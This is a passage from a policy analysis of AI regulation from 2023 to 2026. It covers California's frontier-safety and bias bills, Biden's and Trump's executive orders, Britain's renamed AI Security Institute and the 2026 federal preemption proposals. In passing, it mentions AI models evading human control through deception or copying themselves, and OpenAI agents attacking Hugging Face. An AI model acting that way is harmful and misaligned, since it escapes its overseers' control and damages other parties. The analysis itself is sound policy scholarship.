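David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated the charge of exclusion on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of where AI was heading.

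Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He also said that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing from harming them, and that it preferred a single federal standard to state laws.

Sacks was wrong to blame Anthropic for the "frenzy". Most state AI bills concern bias or consumer deception, and Anthropic did not start the campaign for those. It also endorsed SB 53 only on 8 September 2025, five days before the final vote and after Wiener had been working on such bills for two years.

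Sacks could have made a better case by pointing to a shared funder. The philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his foundation has funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. This overlap is a reason to look for coordination, but it does not show that Anthropic directed the campaign, and the center has called for stricter rules than Anthropic has.

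Amodei's reply that start-ups are exempt does not fully answer the suspicion of regulatory capture, because a law can spare start-ups and still help one large company against another. Anthropic had published a safety policy of the kind SB 53 requires in 2023, so the law required little new work from it, while a competitor with no such policy had to write one. The gain is modest, and the rule may be good for the public anyway, so this is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Anthropic later circulated a federal bill that safety advocates called too weak, which has raised the opposite suspicion.

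Sacks had interests of his own, as a technology investor and as a leading supporter of overriding state AI laws.

### Private verifiers under SB 813

California has since brought back outside audits in a voluntary form, through two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to qualify and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of large AI models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes the result as infrastructure for a voluntary review system. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

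OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would set its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Private verifiers bring a risk of capture that SB 53 alone did not have. If a developer chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to please it, as with the bias auditors that New York City's employers hire. This incentive is stronger for frontier models because there are so few developers. If eight developers were split equally among four verifiers, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work.

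A developer could also shop around for the most lenient verifier, and would gain more from doing so if judges or insurers came to treat a certificate as proof of reasonable care. The original version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries.

The state can reduce these risks by withdrawing recognition from a verifier that does poor work. But the agency has to notice the poor work, and most of the people best able to judge a review of a frontier model work for the developers or the verifiers.

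The registry carries a different risk because, from 2029, only registered people may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law. This restricts entry to the market, and Stigler thought control over entry was the favour established firms value most. If the state sets expensive conditions for registration, existing audit firms will gain and new ones will struggle. New York City avoided this problem by not licensing bias auditors, but this left it with little control over their quality.

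On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, rather than letting those developers choose their own. Assigned evaluators cannot lose a client by being strict, although they may still come to adopt the developers' point of view.

### California's bias bills

Bauer-Kahan had been trying to pass a broad bias rule since 2023. Her first bill failed that year. The second, AB 2930, would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination and to tell people when they used one. She narrowed it to employment in the last weeks of the 2024 session, but it died without a Senate vote in the same week that SB 1047 passed.

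Her third attempt, AB 1018, covered decisions in areas including jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Its sponsors were the labour union Service Employees International Union California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018*. The bill passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June 2025. In September she postponed it for a year to talk with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported.

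One opponent, the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would create liability even for small businesses, raise prices, and hinder useful tools, such as those that speed up credit approvals and detect fraud (CalChamber, 2025). The point about small businesses is fair, because the bill regulated anyone who used a decision tool, including small shops.

Bauer-Kahan revived the bill in August 2026 in a much weaker form. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from a business council in Orange County, lists what she had removed:

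- impact assessments by developers
- audits by third parties
- several kinds of decisions in education
- most duties after a decision, unless the decision went against the person

The amended bill was close to Colorado's 2026 act. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a rejected applicant could have learned which of her characteristics the tool assessed and appealed the decision. The bill still defined disparate impact, but without the assessments it no longer required developers to check for it. The business council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would have created new duties and liability in one state.

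The Senate amended AB 1018 again on 28 August. California requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a final vote, so the vote could not happen before 31 August, the last day of the session. California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) records no action on the bill that day. The Senate passed another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, on 3D-printed guns, the same day, so it had floor time for at least one of her bills.

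McNerney eventually had more success with a narrower subject. His SB 7 would have limited how employers use automated systems to manage, discipline and fire workers. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, and criticised its notice requirements as unfocused. McNerney followed it in 2026 with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September.

SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker can ask for a description of the data used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). A June version also prohibited employers from using such systems to break civil rights law or infer a worker's protected status (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026). The law is therefore partly a bias rule,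 but it mainly keeps a human in charge. It does not require anyone to compare outcomes between groups, and its limits on discipline and firing do not protect job applicants rejected by software.

Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026) counted SB 947 among the session's victories for digital rights. Newsom signed a clearer bias rule the same day. It requires companies that build decision software for clinicians to make reasonable efforts to limit any bias they know about or could foresee (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

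### Bias rules from state agencies

Two state agencies had already done some of what the bills attempted. California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025, three months before SB 53 did. The regulations confirm that an employer can break the state's discrimination law by using an automated system, and they require employers to keep the system's records for four years. They do not require employers to test for bias, but whether an employer tested can count as evidence when a worker sues.

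The California Privacy Protection Agency also adopted rules on automated decisions. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must notify people in advance, explain how it works on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Early drafts went further, but after objections from business groups and a letter from Newsom, the agency limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer can probably avoid them by having a manager genuinely review each result, much as employers in New York City can avoid an audit by giving a score less weight.

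The narrowing is plausibly capture by weakening, since industry asked for it. But Newsom also had to worry about the state's budget and economy, and the agency kept rules that many businesses had opposed.

These regulations also complicate the count of bills. Newsom cited the privacy agency's rules when he vetoed SB 7, so he may have thought the problem was already partly solved.

### Whether the bills competed

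California's 2025 bills fit the distraction claim less well than their outcomes suggest. SB 53, the catastrophic-risk bill, became law, while SB 7 was vetoed and AB 1018 stalled. But Bauer-Kahan herself announced the delay to AB 1018, her own bill, and Wiener, the author of SB 53, had voted for AB 1018 in committee that July, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

The votes show little sign of competition either.

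| Bill | Subject | Recorded floor vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Assembly 48–16 | Vetoed |
| AB 1018 (2025) | Bias | Assembly 50–16 | No Senate vote |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Senate 29–8 | Signed |
| SB 947 (2026) | Work, partly bias | Senate 29–9 | Signed |

In each house, the two kinds of bill did about equally well. Legislators would not have cast 50 votes for AB 1018 if the bills on catastrophic risk had used up their enthusiasm for AI rules.

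The bills differed mainly in who had to comply. SB 53 puts its full duties on perhaps eight companies, at least one of which wanted it. AB 1018 would have applied to thousands of employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, whose trade associations are well established in Sacramento. It would probably have faced those 70 opponents even if nobody had warned of extinction. Bauer-Kahan's first bill failed in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

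Evidence from other states supports the same conclusion. MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* reports that in 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bias bill, Texas scaled one back, Connecticut failed to pass one and Colorado postponed its act. None of these states had enacted a law like SB 53 that could have replaced the bias bills.

If California trades rules on catastrophic risk against rules on bias, it most likely does so when the governor decides which bills to sign. After signing SB 53, Newsom may have felt that he had done enough on AI for one year, or that he could not risk annoying the technology industry twice. His private reasoning is not on record. But in 2026 he signed the two audit bills, SB 947 and the rule on clinical bias within one month, along with a law that makes gene synthesis companies check their customers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what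 it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told him in February that his decisions on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. The headline of an updated version says that labour got "most" of what it wanted. Organised pressure seems to explain his choices better than a fixed limit on how many AI laws he would sign.

This is still weak evidence against the distraction claim. It covers a handful of bills, and one governor decided on all of those that passed. The bills differed in cost, breadth and opposition as well as subject, so comparing any two of them doesn't isolate the effect of subject. Legislators also rewrote the bills repeatedly, so a vote on a bias bill may have been a vote on a version that lobbyists had weakened. One subject could also displace the other before any vote, when a legislator decides what to work on.

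After four years of bias bills, Bauer-Kahan's first bill of the new session is AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Someone who believes the distraction claim could reasonably cite this as a small example of it. But she may have concluded that a bias bill cannot pass yet, or that the past summer's incidents were more urgent, and she can still introduce a bias bill before the usual February deadline.

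## Executive action in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden addressed both aims in Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to collect safety information from the companies that train the largest AI models and to protect people from discrimination by automated systems. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as easily, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025. His administration then withdrew much of the federal support for bias rules. Britain, meanwhile, announced that its AI Safety Institute would not focus on bias. Anyone who had predicted in 2023 that bias would be given lower priority could cite both events as evidence.

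### Two aims in one order

The safety part of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

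The Commerce Department had to make the developers of such models report:

- their training plans, and how they protect training from sophisticated attackers
- who holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how they guard them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities

Until the department set its own criteria, the compute threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about 12 days.

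The order's civil rights part covered many of the same decisions as state bias rules. Biden told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. The housing department had to explain how discrimination law applies to tenant screening and online housing advertisements. The health and agriculture departments had to advise states on automated benefit decisions, including how people could appeal to a human. The order only "encouraged" two independent financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias.

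Developers had to give the government information, while employers and landlords mostly got explanations of laws they already had to obey. This difference probably reflects the powers Biden had rather than a ranking of the two harms. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets a president demand information from industry for national defence, so it would have been a poor basis for requiring landlords to audit tenant scores.

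The two parts also overlapped slightly. The order's definition of red-teaming counted discriminatory outputs among the flaws testers might find. But the test results developers had to report straight away concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and models that copy themselves.

### What agencies had done before the revocation

A tracker by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, followed each task until June 2024.

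| Task | Deadline | Progress by mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report on large models | January 2024 | In progress |
| Bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices | January 2024 | Done |
| Guidance on automated decisions about public benefits | April 2024 | Done |
| Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | April 2024 | Done |
| Guidance on hiring by federal contractors | October 2024 | Done, six months early |

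The Commerce Department had sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, but Stanford HAI noted that the department had not disclosed which companies had to answer. In September, four months before the revocation, the department proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company that planned a training run above the threshold within six months would have had to notify the department in its next quarterly report, then answer any questions within 30 days.

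The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced". It expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. That work would hardly keep a competitor out of a market where one training run can cost $100 million, so the proposal is a poor example of regulatory capture that works by excluding competitors.

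By the end, the agencies had finished more of the work on bias, but most of it was advice. The work on safety was compulsory but had produced only one survey and a draft rule.

### The revocation and the deleted guidance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, number 14110, along with dozens of others. The list of revoked orders opens with Biden's 2021 order on racial equity (Federal Register, 2025). The AI order is item (ggg), the 59th, according to a note in the legal database CounselStack. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed order 14179, telling his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025).

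Federal agencies quickly removed their guidance on AI bias. On 27 January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law at work, took its AI documents off its website (Cullen, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, 2025). The Labor Department also took down material, including the advice to federal contractors that Biden's order had required and a set of best practices for developers and employers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The commission's pages were still missing in March 2026, by which time four states had passed their own laws on AI in employment (National Law Review, *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance*, 2026).

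Deleting a web page left employment discrimination illegal under statutes that a president cannot revoke, so an employer whose software broke the law in 2024 could break the same law in 2025. The safety part arguably lost more at first, because no statute specifically required frontier developers to send the government their test results. Bias rules lost more ground over the following months, when the administration turned from guidance to enforcement.

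### The order against disparate-impact liability

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end, as far as possible, liability for disparate impact, the unintentional kind of discrimination. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), Trump argued that this liability works by "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". The reasoning is that an employer who can be sued over unequal results will consider race to even them out. That can happen, but an employer can also respond by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job.

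The order told agencies to give such cases low priority. It also told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws that impose this liability, according to the National Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents. Workers can still sue, because Trump could not abolish the liability himself. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that the Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

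The housing department went further than lowering priorities, and in a memo of 16 September 2025 it stopped using disparate impact and told staff to concentrate on cases with strong evidence of intent, the National Association of Realtors reports. In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts, according to PolicyRisk's *HUD Backs Off Disparate Impact Enforcement in Fair Housing Rules* (2026).

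Suppose a landlord's screening software accepts 80 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 similar Black applicants. The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 80, or about 0.63. An investigator could previously have used that gap to ask the landlord to justify the software's scoring. Under the memo, the investigator needs strong evidence that someone meant to exclude Black tenants, and software trained on old eviction records is unlikely to provide any. A rejected tenant can still go to court within two years, but has to find a lawyer and get the records. Most disputes about biased software involve unequal results without strong evidence of intent, so the change removes federal enforcement against much of the discrimination that bias rules are meant to prevent.

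In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the main federal law on credit discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) connects the rule to Trump's order. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

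Lenders and landlords gain from these changes, but that does not establish regulatory capture. Trump gave his own ideological reasons, and neither the order nor these accounts of the rule show that lenders or landlords supplied them. If the intent of Congress is the measure of the public interest, weaker enforcement in employment goes against it, because Congress explicitly wrote disparate impact into employment law. The case is less clear for credit, because the bureau now maintains that the credit statute never authorised disparate-impact claims.

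### "Woke AI"

Three months after the order on disparate impact, Trump signed order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers can build into AI. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes Trump as saying at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order also uses the language of extinction, calling DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", as quoted in Fetaverse's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

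The order is worded broadly but applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). Guidance may make exceptions for national security systems.

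If a chatbot made every surgeon in its stories a man, a tester could have reported the pattern as a flaw under Biden's order. If the developer then retrained it to include women, a purchasing official who thought the retraining expressed an ideological judgment could object under Trump's order. Trump's order is easier to justify when applied to a chatbot that gets historical facts wrong to seem inclusive, because such answers are false whatever the motive.

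The order doesn't stop a private employer from correcting its hiring software. It might still affect other customers, since a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for everyone.

### The December order against state laws

By the end of 2025, most of the remaining AI rules in the United States were state laws. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to limit them. The order says state laws create a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes that is particularly hard on start-ups. Its only example of a state law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it claims "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

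That quotation omits the act's word "unlawful", and the act required reasonable care, not equal results. A lender can also sometimes avoid a discriminatory effect without a false output. Suppose a credit tool correctly estimates that an applicant has a 10% chance of default. A lender that rejects applicants above 8% can raise that limit to 12% for everyone and approve her without changing the estimate. Trump's objection is stronger when a developer alters the estimate itself.

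The order set several agencies to work:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter truthful outputs, which led to its July 2026 proposal on Colorado.

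Trump also asked two advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws. Under the order, the bill may not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers can add other exceptions. The listed exceptions do not include bias rules or catastrophic-risk rules. They apply only to the bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

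Rules on catastrophic risk were also vulnerable, because the Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure requirements, so a hostile official could have tried to put both on the list. But the administration's first court action against a state AI law was in Colorado and concerned rules against bias.

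David Sacks, one of the two advisers drafting the bill, also had a say in which state laws the government would challenge. His background as a technology investor gave the industry a possible way to influence policy, but the order does not show whether anyone used it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain separated the two aims more quietly. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

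Kyle gave three reasons. The name matched what the public expected of such a body, the country could not benefit from AI without reducing its risks, and other programmes in his department already dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports efforts to correct discrimination, and the department's AI assurance work, which covers checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. The letter does not include budgets for either.

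The institute continued to consider the more speculative dangers. Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's 2025 safety report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Accounts differ on how much changed. Kyle told Sifted and other outlets that the institute's work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the department had said the institute would no longer focus on bias. These statements are consistent only if the institute had done little on bias before. Hogarth's account has some support, because the organisers of Britain's 2023 summit had already argued that existing bodies were better placed to deal with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace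 Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among the experts who objected.

At the same time, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to study how AI could improve public services. The partnership is relevant to regulatory capture because a government that wants a developer's help may be reluctant to criticise it. But nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic asked the institute to leave out bias, and Kyle kept the weapons and cyberattack testing that affects Anthropic most directly.

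### Distraction or party politics

In the United States, partisan opposition to anti-discrimination policy explains the loss of AI bias protections better than the claim that extinction warnings drew attention away from them. The warnings did not stop Biden's agencies from publishing guidance on hiring, housing and benefits in the spring of 2024, nearly a year after the extinction statement, and that work ended when the presidency changed party.

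Trump's orders also attack disparate impact and DEI as wrong in themselves. None of them proposes cutting bias work to give officials more time for weapons or loss of control. The cuts extended far beyond AI, and fear of extinction can't explain all of them. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) withdrew the housing department's advice on online advertisements along with seven other documents, including two on assistance animals and one on people with limited English. Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* describes a coordinated move by federal regulators towards pursuing only intentional discrimination.

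General opposition to regulation explains some of the rest. The housing notice cites two deregulation orders but not the order on disparate impact, and Trump accused Biden of trying to "paralyze" the AI industry. That opposition put both kinds of rule at risk, and the reporting duty for frontier developers ended on the same day that the bias guidance lost its backing. The White House Accord of September 2026, which contains voluntary safety commitments, can't have caused the earlier cuts because it came more than a year after the order on disparate impact.

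The distraction claim fits the British case better than the American one. In his letter, Kyle treats bias as a real problem, so hostility to discrimination law is an unlikely motive. He also presented the change as a choice to focus on the "most serious risks" rather than bias, which is close to what critics had feared. But the institute's work also covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which already harm people, so it did not simply exchange present harms for future ones.

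American politics may also have influenced Britain. Kyle renamed the institute less than four weeks after Trump took office, and Fortune noted that Kyle's remarks on growth resembled American arguments against being too cautious about AI. Leaving out both bias and free speech would have avoided two subjects that easily offended the new administration. Kyle gave no such reason, so this is a guess based on timing and wording. The department's spending on fairness and on the institute, before and after February 2025, would show whether Britain moved resources away from work on bias or only described an existing division of work.

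## The 2026 federal bills and the override of state law

Congress could set national rules on catastrophic risk and end state bias rules in the same vote. The two kinds of rule would then compete even if legislators had time for both, because a vote for the first would also be a vote to end the second. Three federal proposals from 2026, none of them law, come close to this trade to different degrees: the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act of July, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

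### Why Congress would make the trade

Many technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws so that they face one set of rules instead of fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which would have put almost nothing in their place. In March 2026 the White House tried again, calling for an end to state AI rules on both safety and discrimination. Technology companies and investors praised the idea, but it put the administration in conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

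After a 99 to 1 defeat, anyone who wanted to override state AI laws had to offer something in return. National rules on catastrophic risk are a natural offer, because they bind only a few companies and many legislators want them. A legislator who cares most about catastrophic risk may then accept an override that also ends state laws on other subjects.

Let F be the good that the new federal rules would do, S the good done by the state catastrophic-risk laws they replace, and L the good done by every other state law that the override blocks, including laws that states would have passed later. The trade helps the public if:

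F > S + L

If F is 10, S is 4 and L is 8, the public loses 2 overall. If Congress overrides only the state laws that its own rules replace, L is zero and the public gains 6. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, calls this narrower version "one-to-one preemption". Most of the argument over the three texts is about L, the loss from overriding state laws that the federal rules don't replace.

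### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) explains that Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but accepted real duties for developers, while Trahan had wanted more oversight but accepted an override of state law.

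The draft's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports closely follow California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and deadlines. The draft adds audits by private "independent verification organisations", which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, these organisations would check whether a developer follows its framework and judge whether the framework is good enough. The audits would take place twice a year, according to IAPP.

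The second job matters more, because a company can comply with SB 53 by following a thin framework, as Bullock thinks xAI does. A federal auditor could object to the framework itself, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what companies publish. The draft would also give the center $100 million a year, up from about $15 million. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate and the developer did nothing.

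The same summary covers subjects from school lessons on AI to layoff notices. It includes no duty to check software for discrimination, so people who rely on state bias rules would get no federal replacement for any they lost.

### Which hiring laws the June draft would end

For three years, states would be unable to enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists civil rights and workplace laws among these. A state's ordinary ban on job discrimination would therefore stay in force. A law written specifically for hiring software does not apply to everyone, so whether a state could enforce it depends on whether it regulates the development of a model or what happens afterwards.

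The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as choosing its training objectives, training it, and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate products built from a finished model. Three hiring rules show where the line falls:

- New York City makes employers publish how a tool in use has treated different groups. This regulates use, so it would survive.
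- Suppose a state makes a vendor test a résumé screener that the vendor built on another company's model. The vendor has not developed a model, so this would probably survive too.
- Suppose a state makes a vendor that trains its own scoring model check the training data for bias first. This regulates training, so the draft would probably block it.

The third rule is close to the duty that the EU has postponed until December 2027.

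Bullock expects courts to read the clause broadly, by looking at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft by forbidding employers to buy any hiring model whose developer had not checked its training data. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" override Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions.

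Out of Control's newsletter reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, objects that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". The draft overrides laws on developing AI models, whereas Colorado regulates people who build or use decision software, most of whom don't train models. The reply concedes that the draft might exempt a few of those people from Colorado's duties, but not that it would override the whole act.

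The reply is more convincing about Colorado, whose act mostly requires notices, explanations and appeals. A lender can provide all of these without retraining a model. But the reply also treats model development as something that only a few companies do, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. That is true of frontier models, but the definition it quotes covers any set of weights learned from data, including a résumé scorer that a start-up trains on one computer. Many hiring and credit tools are small models of this kind, and a bias law aimed at how their makers train them would be at real risk of being overridden.

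Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, thinks this override of state law would cripple bias law. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that discrimination can't be fixed in the finished product and that the evidence of it is in records only developers control. Both claims are too strong, because an employer can compare the shares of men and women a tool selects without seeing any training data, and can lower a cut-off score or stop using the tool. ARI is right that finding the cause usually requires the developer's records, and that correcting the model itself means changing its training. Under the draft, states could still expose a biased tool but would be less able to make its developer fix it.

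### Objections from several directions

Labour union leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the federal government would have the staff to enforce it.

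Most of the safety groups quoted at the time rejected the deal, even though it offered what they had wanted for years. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits and the attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that the draft did not justify the override. He cited child safety and consumer protection as areas where states had already done more.

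This is evidence against the version of the distraction claim in which people worried about catastrophe would willingly give up everyone else's protections to get their own. They were partly protecting their own interests, though, because states had passed the only American laws on frontier safety and an override would also stop states from strengthening them. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", called the federal part the best yet proposed but judged the whole draft worse than nothing, mainly because of the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

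The draft drew opposition from people who wanted more regulation, people who wanted less, and people who mainly wanted the states to decide. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" put trade secrets at risk. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers worried about losing their powers.

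### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the catastrophic-risk part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tier below. Developers in all three tiers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
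|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

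A newcomer that trains one large model for $150 million would be in the lowest tier, so the bill would be a poor way for established companies to shut out competitors. But a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion on research and sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer operations.

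Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to tell the police if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than SB 53. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that it did not need to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, 30 times SB 53's highest fine.

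The licensed organisations would apply a cost-benefit test. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 expected deaths

If the assessor expected the model's medical uses to save 200 lives, the model could pass. The assessor would have to estimate both figures, with little data for the first. The test does not count discrimination as a harm, because it covers only catastrophic risk.

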